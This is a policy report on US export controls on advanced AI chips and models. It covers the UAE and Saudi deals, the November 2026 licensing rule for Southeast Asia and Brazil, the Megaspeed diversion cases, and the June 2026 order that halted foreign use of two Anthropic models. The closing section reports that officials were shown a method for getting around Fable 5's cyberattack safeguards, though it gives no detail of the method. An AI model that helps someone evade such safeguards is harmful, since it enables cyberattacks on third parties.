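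These gaps do not prove that the US government is holding chips back, because data centres take time to build and Nvidia has other customers waiting. For G42, construction is now more likely than licensing to be the bottleneck.

### What the two states promised

The governments have not published the full agreements, but official statements and press reports show most of the conditions:

- Chinese equipment. G42 removed Huawei hardware from its data centres. Officials and companies in both countries told Washington that they would keep Chinese supply chains separate or drop Chinese technology altogether.
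- Security and customer checks. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 commits both to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and data protection, and on "know your customer" checks, which are meant to establish who is really renting the chips.
- Assurances between governments. The Trump administration required these from Saudi Arabia before it could buy advanced chips, according to the draft rule that Alper and Nellis described. The UAE made its own in the framework of May 2025.
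- Matching investment. For each dollar that the UAE invests in AI data centres at home, it is to invest a dollar in American ones. In July 2026 it reaffirmed this commitment to "matching investments", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest in the United States, and in November 2025 it raised its general pledge to almost $1 trillion.
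- Limits on Chinese AI firms. In May 2025 it was still unclear whether Chinese companies would be allowed to train models in the UAE's new data centres. Customer checks should keep many of them out, and the general American rules on end uses and end users apply even to companies that no longer need a licence.

The investment pledges are the hardest to verify. The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is about two and a half times its annual GDP, and nobody outside the two governments can tell how much of it Emirati funds would have invested in America anyway. Some of the investment predated the framework. CSIS pointed out that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX became one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, in January 2025, four months earlier.

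### The war on Iran and the easing of July 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The UAE helped, and in July BIS moved it into the trusted group A:5, saying the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described access to chips as a reward for that help, relaying the Wall Street Journal.

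BIS gave other reasons in the Federal Register. It praised the UAE's export control system and mentioned that an American export control officer works there. It added that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. According to Freifeld, the UAE is the only member of group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes.

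The exemption covers only recipients that BIS has approved by name. Many reports missed this limit, according to The National Law Review. BIS approved the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. MGX was promised only a favourable review.

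The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by then, and if they do not, they will have to apply again to keep their status. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean anything from registering in the United States to having American owners. This is a highly unusual request to make of a firm whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. It also lets the United States keep some of its leverage over G42 while exempting it from licences.

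The procedure for new approvals is faster than ordinary licensing. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, where some officials had doubted G42, has no stated role. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate licences for companies like G42.

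Saudi Arabia got nothing comparable. It remains outside group A:5, and Humain still needs a licence for every purchase, despite the kingdom's formal ally status. Licensing may also become less generous. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post in November 2026, Gulf governments worried that this would make Washington more reluctant to approve exports, Hancock reported, and some members of Congress used the occasion to press for stricter chip laws.

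### The threat over digital services taxes

A digital services tax is a tax on the revenue that large online companies earn in a country. It falls mainly on American firms such as Google and Meta. In 2025 Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria had one, and all but Austria are NATO allies of the United States. On 25 August 2025 President Trump warned on social media that unless countries removed digital taxes or regulations that discriminated against American companies, he would impose new tariffs on their goods and restrict exports of American technology and chips to them.

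No chip restriction seems to have followed, and by December 2026 BIS had not imposed a licence requirement on chips for any of the five countries. BIS added other countries in November 2026 because of diversion, not taxes. Officials could not quietly delay chips for France as they had for the Gulf, because exporters did not need a licence to ship there, so there were no applications to hold. They would have had to issue a new rule or send letters to individual companies, and the companies would probably have complained.

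Trump also had less need to use chips as a threat while he could use tariffs. In June 2025, two months before the post, Canada dropped its digital services tax after he broke off trade talks over it. American negotiators may still have brought up chips in private, but there is no public record that the threat was carried out.

### A price for access or unrelated pressure

The conditions could be what made the United States willing to sell chips it would otherwise have withheld, or they could be a way of extracting things that have little to do with security. The first explanation fits 2023 and 2024 well. American officials were worried about G42 before most of the licence requirements existed, and they demanded measures that addressed those worries: removing the Huawei equipment, securing the buildings and checking the customers. Microsoft got its licences when it met the security conditions.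 The earlier policy had already let Microsoft's chips through, so it was never quite a blanket restriction, although an analyst in The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025) called the policy of late 2025 "a shift from blanket restriction to managed diffusion".

Matching investment fits the second reading better because, like the investment demand in the 2026 draft, it does nothing to prevent diversion. The best security argument for it is that the United States should not let too much of the world's computing power move abroad, and BIS wrote in July 2026 that the UAE's access should not compromise the American "digital infrastructure buildout". But a government with that concern could cap chip exports, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. Matching investment lets the UAE buy as many chips as it can afford, provided it can also afford to invest the same amount again.

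Foreign policy is another part of the explanation. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the agreements as economic and geopolitical statecraft that puts American companies at the centre of the Gulf's AI plans. A partner's help in a war is a sensible reason to favour it, but is little evidence of who rents its servers. The UAE itself stresses security. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the country's commitments, including the Pax Silica Declaration, a State Department initiative on economic security that the UAE joined in January 2026.

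Senator Warren suspects a private motive. In July 2026 she said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. Neither deal shows that anyone exchanged chips for money, but both make the official reasons harder to accept, especially for MGX, which BIS singled out in one sentence without explanation.

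The UAE had bargaining power. It volunteered the $1.4 trillion before the framework existed, and it got better access than any other Gulf state. Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they accepted the security case for the controls and mainly resented how the United States applied them and how it had classified their country. A poorer partner with the same security record would have had much less to offer. Jordan, formally an American ally, has needed licences for just as long but cannot afford to invest in American data centres on that scale.

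## Licences against resale and remote use in Southeast Asia and Brazil

Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Jordan but not to Malaysia. By then, Chinese companies were renting computing power in Malaysian data centres, and American investigators had spent about two years looking into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 addressed both concerns by requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for chips anywhere in the world that a data centre uses to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power.

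### Reselling chips and renting them out

Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders 50 servers, each with eight H100s, and tells the supplier that they are for a data centre in Malaysia. Before November 2026 the supplier normally needed no licence for this sale. Once the servers are in Malaysia, the trading company sells them to another firm, which ships them to Shenzhen. This practice, called diversion, breaks American law when the servers are shipped to Shenzhen, but the supplier has an ordinary invoice for a legal sale, and the only lie may be in a form that the trading company signed.

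Diversion seems to happen on a large scale. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that 17 people had been charged under the Trump administration, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

Remote access lets a Chinese company use advanced chips without importing them. It can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there, train a model and download the result. It may not need a fast connection. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

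Renting computing power was also legal in most cases, because BIS had long held that providing it over a network is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS's November rule regulates the chips inside the data centre, so it does not rely on that bill.

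A government has to check for resale and remote use in different ways. An inspector who finds all 400 H100s in their racks in Malaysia can rule out diversion for the moment, but still does not know who is using them. To find out, the government needs the data centre's contracts and customer records, and probably has to investigate who owns the customers.

### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed rents out computing power and was a large customer of Nvidia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies. That would pay for 200,000 to 300,000 chips if each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 to $60,000, which is only a rough guess. By comparison, the United States licensed up to 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025. Megaspeed may have received far fewer chips than this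 estimate, because the $12 billion refers to deals rather than deliveries.

The Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

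Singapore's police and customs service had opened their own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, on suspicion of false declarations in server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs stated in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the government expects companies in Singapore to take other countries' export controls into account, but does not enforce another country's unilateral controls. Singapore can therefore prosecute a buyer for lying to a server supplier, but not simply for breaking an American export rule.

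Evidence from suppliers, some of them American, is therefore important. The authorities found insufficient evidence that Huang had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases, and cited the limited information they had received, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports the ministry's complaint that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially in another case involving the American server maker Supermicro. If that is right, the United States was slow to help a partner investigate the kind of fraud that later led it to restrict that partner's chip supply.

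Singapore has brought charges in at least one case of this kind. On 13 November 2026, the Singapore Police Force announced charges against a fifth person and two more companies over false statements to server suppliers (*Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged*, 2026). The case may not involve Megaspeed.

Some of Megaspeed's hardware went to Malaysia, where its affiliate Speedmatrix has an office in Johor, the state that borders Singapore. Speedmatrix reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). Malaysia's trade ministry said that Speedmatrix imported its own servers and chips for use in rented data centres. The company had cited the ministry's checks in its defence, but the ministry denied having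 cleared Megaspeed and described its visits as routine monitoring (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

Whether Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed needed licences depends partly on who ultimately owns the company. The two US departments call it Singaporean, while Johnson calls it Chinese. If its ultimate parent is in China, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply it in either Singapore or Malaysia. If it is not, exporters generally needed a licence only if they knew the chips were going on to China or to another prohibited use, and Megaspeed could legally rent the chips to Chinese customers.

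Around 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). By then, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to the company for 17 months. The blacklisting may still affect other suppliers and anyone who wants to sell Megaspeed second-hand chips.

### A dropped plan, a Malaysian permit and new guidance

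In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping chips there without a licence for the first few months. The department never issued the rule, but it included both countries on the November 2026 list.

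Ten days after Bloomberg's story, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a new rule requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. The permit falls under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's main export control law. Exporters also have to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that goods not on Malaysia's control list will be misused.

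The permit was a real concession to American concerns because, unlike Singapore, Malaysia gave its officials a legal reason to stop shipments of American chips to China. But the permit applies only to chips that leave the country, so a Malaysian data centre could still rent thousands of H100s remotely to a Chinese company without one. The permit did not keep Malaysia off the later list, though it may have helped the country avoid the 2025 rule. No official has confirmed that it did.

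BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that sales of chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence, even if the chips were going to Malaysia or Japan. The guidance did not restrict Malaysian-owned buyers or stop Chinese companies from renting chips. A Chinese company that could not equip its own data centre in Johor could still rent chips in a Malaysian-owned one.

The requirement can also be hard to apply. If a Chinese founder set up a company in Singapore with money from several countries, an exporter would have to decide whether the company has an ultimate parent and, if so, where that parent is. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore told data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China or another embargoed country.

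### Licences for five countries

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over an affair with Megaspeed's former head. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which allowed it to put the rule into force before asking for comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The 2025 draft suggests that officials had been considering licences for at least two of the five countries long before the scandal, though the scandal probably sped up the rule.

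BIS said in its press release that the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed the work on the rule and written its text. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will still process the applications, so its officials could be applying a policy they did not choose.

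It is unclear how strictly officials will apply the licence requirements. BIS promised case-by-case review for data centres that serve Chinese companies, but its explanation of the requirement for the five countries gives no review policy. A presumption of approval seems most likely, because BIS added the five to the part of the regulations that covers countries such as Jordan and Vietnam, which have had that presumption since 2023. But the Gulf states also had it when officials held up their large orders in 2024, so buyers in the five countries could still face delays.

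The requirement covers resales within the five countries as well as imports. Morrison Foerster noted that shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period.

BIS also said it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status for the country under US export controls. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The import restrictions would reach furthest, since they could hurt exporters with no connection to AI chips, such as those selling furniture or palm oil. This part of the rule is still only a threat, and BIS has not said what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore could be vulnerable because it openly declines to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. It could answer that it has prosecuted fraud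 and let American agents inspect a suspect company on its territory, which is more than many countries do.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list, so it also serves as a warning to countries not yet on it. Smugglers who lose their supply in Malaysia will presumably try elsewhere, and BIS can use the same rationale to act there.

### When a data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese customers

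The control on remote access applies worldwide, including in countries such as Japan and Germany whose own companies need no licence for AI chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Most of the companies affected will be Chinese. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s:

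12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Chips needed to reach the threshold (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The 760 H100s would fill 95 ordinary servers. The 200 B300s would fit into three of Nvidia's large racks, which hold 72 each.

This is small for an AI data centre, but a company could stay just below the threshold and still train a model that would have been among the world's best two years ago. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 760 H800s. Training a leading model of late 2026 on that many chips would take far too long.

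Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese firm. This is below the threshold, so the company needs no licence for that rental. If the Chinese firm asks for another 500, the company must get a licence before it agrees, even if the chips have been in the building for a year. It also needs the licence if the second 500 are in its other building in Kuala Lumpur and the two are "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system.

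The Chinese firm could instead rent 500 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each data centre can handle its own share of users' requests. The threshold therefore restricts training more than use, which fits BIS's stated aim of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

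BIS is less clear about whether to add together the computing power used by several Chinese customers. Its explanation refers in some places to computing power for "companies" and in another to that for "an entity". Two Chinese firms renting 400 H100s each would probably put the data centre above the threshold under the first wording, but might not under the second. Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

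The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which videos or products a user sees. A Chinese social media company can therefore keep using rented American chips for its video feed. Recommender systems do pose less of a threat, as BIS reasoned, but the same chips can also train a chatbot. A data centre that relies on the exemption may have to monitor how its customer uses the chips, which cloud companies usually try to avoid.

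Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The 90 days do not apply to ordinary exports to the five countries, which have needed licences since 19 November, although Johnson described them as a deadline for companies with pending chip sales. A data centre that misses the deadline and continues the service will "face future export restrictions". This is a strange penalty for a legal requirement, and BIS may have chosen it because a data centre that keeps serving an old customer isn't exporting or transferring anything. Morrison Foerster also thought BIS had made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects for Chinese companies.

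For a data centre that depends on Chinese customers, this 90-day deadline could matter more than the licence requirement for new chips. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so an operator that spends a month studying the rule before applying could easily miss it. BIS would review the application case by case and might approve it, whereas a direct sale of B300s to the same Chinese customer would face a presumption of denial.

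### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Asked about the rule the day after its release, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could help American officials carry out checks in Singapore and would act firmly against companies that used the country to get around export controls. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reported that his government was still studying the rule's effects. Wong didn't threaten retaliation or dispute the US government's right to impose the rule.

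Wong was fairly relaxed about the effect on trade, because most of the chips Singapore appears to import never arrive there. In 2025, 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales was booked in Singapore, while only 1% of the chips were used there. Multinational companies, including Nvidia's American customers, commonly pay for goods through a Singapore office and have them delivered elsewhere, though the gap has often raised suspicions of smuggling. The licence requirement depends on where the chips go, so a server that an American company pays for in Singapore and installs in Texas is unaffected.

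The figures are therefore very weak evidence of how much diversion goes through Singapore, and they do not rule it out. Even one-twentieth of the gap between 22% and 1% would be about as many chips as Singapore itself uses, and a few dishonest orders would be easy to miss among the many legitimate orders for chips that never enter the country.

The remaining 1% worried Wong's government more, because these chips run in Singapore's own data centres. It is also a large share for a country with less than 0.1% of the world's population. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore would seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. On 17 November she met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for it. They also acknowledged their governments' good record of cooperation, although BIS had named Singapore as a diversion risk the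 day before.

Such an arrangement could resemble the UAE's, with a list of approved buyers who need no licence. Singapore is in a good position to negotiate one. It has already let BIS inspect a company on its territory, and Teo pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all expanded there. If Singapore succeeds, the licence requirement will have worked as a bargaining tool, as it did in the Gulf.

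Malaysia had been on the defensive over Megaspeed before the rule came out. As of 10 November it had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, and three days later its trade ministry said it was checking for illegal re-exports of chips. Megaspeed has put Malaysia in a more difficult position than Singapore, which could cite an investigation nearly two years old. Malaysia had a permit rule for outgoing chips, but the reported shipments to Speedmatrix all came before it, and it would not have applied to chips that stayed in Johor for Chinese customers to rent.

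### Why Brazil is on the list

BIS justified all five listings by citing a risk of diversion. That argument is easiest to accept for Malaysia and Singapore, where there are investigations, known companies and many shipments. Thailand and Indonesia are nearby and could take over some of the trade if licences were required only for their neighbours. Brazil is far from China, and BIS gave no separate explanation for including it.

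Brazil may be listed partly because it attracts Chinese technology companies. In December 2025 TikTok announced a very large data centre project in the north-eastern state of Ceará. But the rule's other controls already cover such cases. If TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, buys the chips, the exporter needs a licence because ByteDance is headquartered in China. If a Brazilian company buys them and rents them to ByteDance, the worldwide control on data centres applies. Listing Brazil therefore adds a licence requirement mainly for buyers with no Chinese connection.

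A political motive is also possible. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because of the prosecution of his ally, former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro. There is no evidence that this dispute influenced the chip rule, and American agencies may have intelligence about smuggling through Brazil that they cannot publish. On the public record, though, Brazil's listing is the hardest of the five to justify on security grounds, and Brazil is one of the two formal US allies among them.

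### Whom the exemption for American companies favours

American-owned companies need no licence in the five countries as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan described as monthly. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to approve a licence.

There is a reasonable security argument for the exemption. American prosecutors can reach a company in Seattle much more easily than one in Johor, and a large cloud company would risk a great deal by smuggling servers to China. BIS also learns from the reports where the chips went, which it did not systematically know before. The exemption does not allow American companies to rent more than 760 H100s to Chinese customers, because the control on data centres has no exception for them.

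But all of this would more or less apply to a large Japanese or British cloud company too. Those companies can buy as many chips as they like at home and would have strong reasons to obey American law abroad, yet they need a licence for a data centre in Thailand. The draft that Bloomberg described in 2025 was more generous to allies, at least for its first few months. If diversion were the only concern, BIS could have exempted companies from trusted countries in return for the same monthly reports. Exempting only American companies gave them an advantage over competitors from allied countries as well as over local firms.

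The licences may have little effect on companies that only own the buildings. A Malaysian property company can still lease a data centre to Microsoft, which will bring its own chips. A local company that wants to own the chips and sell computing power must either wait for a licence or rent capacity from an American competitor and resell it, with less profit and control. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS repealed in the same document, would have pushed business towards American cloud companies in much the same way.

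### Nvidia stops shipments

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. The report did not mention Brazil.

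The US government had not ordered Nvidia to halt shipments. A licence requirement is only the second step on the scale of restrictions, but this one immediately affected buyers in these four countries like a much harsher restriction, because Nvidia chose to ship nothing until it understood the rule. Nvidia had good reason to be careful after its dealings with Megaspeed. It is unclear whether Nvidia also stopped shipping to American-owned data centres, which would have been stricter than the law because the rule exempts them.

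By early December 2026 there was no public report of a licence granted or refused for any of the five countries. A report that early would have been surprising. If BIS kept to its 2025 average, an application filed on 19 November would get an answer around 20 January 2027. If it took the 76 days that the chip industry reported for allied countries in early 2025, the answer would come in early February.

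## The June 2026 order that stopped foreign use of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to keep foreign nationals everywhere from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that night, and the general public did not get access back until 1 July. This export control cut off models that customers in allied countries were already using. Nvidia's halt that November kept buyers in four countries waiting for new servers but did not stop any server they already had.

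The order covered software that people use over the internet, not chips. But the department used the same regulations and the same kind of letter to restrict Nvidia's sales in 2022, so the case is some evidence of how it might treat allies when it restricts chip exports.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

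Project Glasswing had already caused trouble with one ally, South Korea. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, was among roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to the project in early June, which gave it access to an AI model. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke that access, and that Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom earns almost nothing in China, so the objection was apparently to its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests there. The United States relies on one of those affiliates, SK Hynix, the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, for the hardware that runs such models.

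The government issued the June order out of concern that users might get around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before giving a foreign national access to either model, News Times (2026) reported, citing a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen.

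Anthropic disabled both models worldwide by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived, according to the R Street Institute. It could in principle have kept serving Americans and applied for licences for everyone else. But it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and by its own account it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, far too many for BIS to license individually.

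The order applied to foreign nationals of every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations define a foreign national as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users on that basis, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept access while a British official in London lost it. Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals would also have lost access, and some of them presumably worked on the safeguards that the government wanted to fix.

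### How access came back

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce ordered a stop to foreign access | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce eased the order for Mythos 5 | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the order | Nobody until the next day | US organisations |
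| 1 July | Anthropic restored general access | The public, worldwide | US organisations, with foreign partners still to follow |

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. The meetings first led to a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counts more than 100 of them, all American companies and agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The French government, for example, still could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer at a listed American company could. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

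The third letter, on 30 June, stated that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. SC Media UK reported that this followed the introduction of nationality checks, but Anthropic's announcement describes none, and such checks would have had little purpose without the licence requirement.

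In return, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious attempts at misuse quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter to block the method that had alarmed officials. The department does not seem to have asked allied governments for anything, in contrast to its dealings with the Gulf states.

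The return of Mythos 5 was less complete. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners, and it gave no date for when they would get it. Anthropic no longer legally needed a licence to supply them, so officials evidently kept some informal say over who got the model.

### A dispute over one company

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.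 It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the method was, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company reported that several older and weaker models had reproduced the results. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the new filter stops the method in more than 99% of cases, so the government did get a real improvement. This doesn't show that a worldwide cutoff was necessary to get it.

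Some evidence suggested a motive beyond security. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and the administration reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other developers. But on 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. This makes it less likely that the order was meant purely to retaliate against Anthropic. It also suggests that the government could get a similar result without an export control if the company cooperated.

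### The legal basis and its weak points

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to an export control expert cited in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the department had never used the first power before.

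The fear was reasonable, and the law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave it a factual basis. But the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. A provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a law firm in Toronto, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

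Lawyers had a more basic doubt about whether Anthropic had exported anything. A customer in Toronto who types a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. BIS had long held that remote access is not an export, and the House would have had little need to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had power over such access.

The department needed a different argument for foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS does not count theoretical or potential access as a release. The department would probably point to distillation, in which a rival lab asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay compares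 this to software. Under the rules, giving a foreign national a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, although a determined engineer can work back from it to the original code. If that possibility does not make sharing the program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and considered the authority "plausible". He suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for developing regulated tools for cyberattacks. This theory would support a control on those answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not filter them out, which the two sides disputed.

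The Diffusion Rule had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. That listing was still in the regulations, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as gone because the administration had rescinded the rule in 2025. The listing would not have helped Lutnick much, because a control on weights does not cover people who use a model without receiving its weights.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The November 2026 rule on rented chips did not resolve them either, perhaps because officials did not want a permanent rule to depend on the theory behind the June letter.

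### No exception for allies

Britain had a good claim to an exception. Its AI Security Institute had received both models before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The prime minister's office lobbied the White House for an exemption the weekend after the order, but Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

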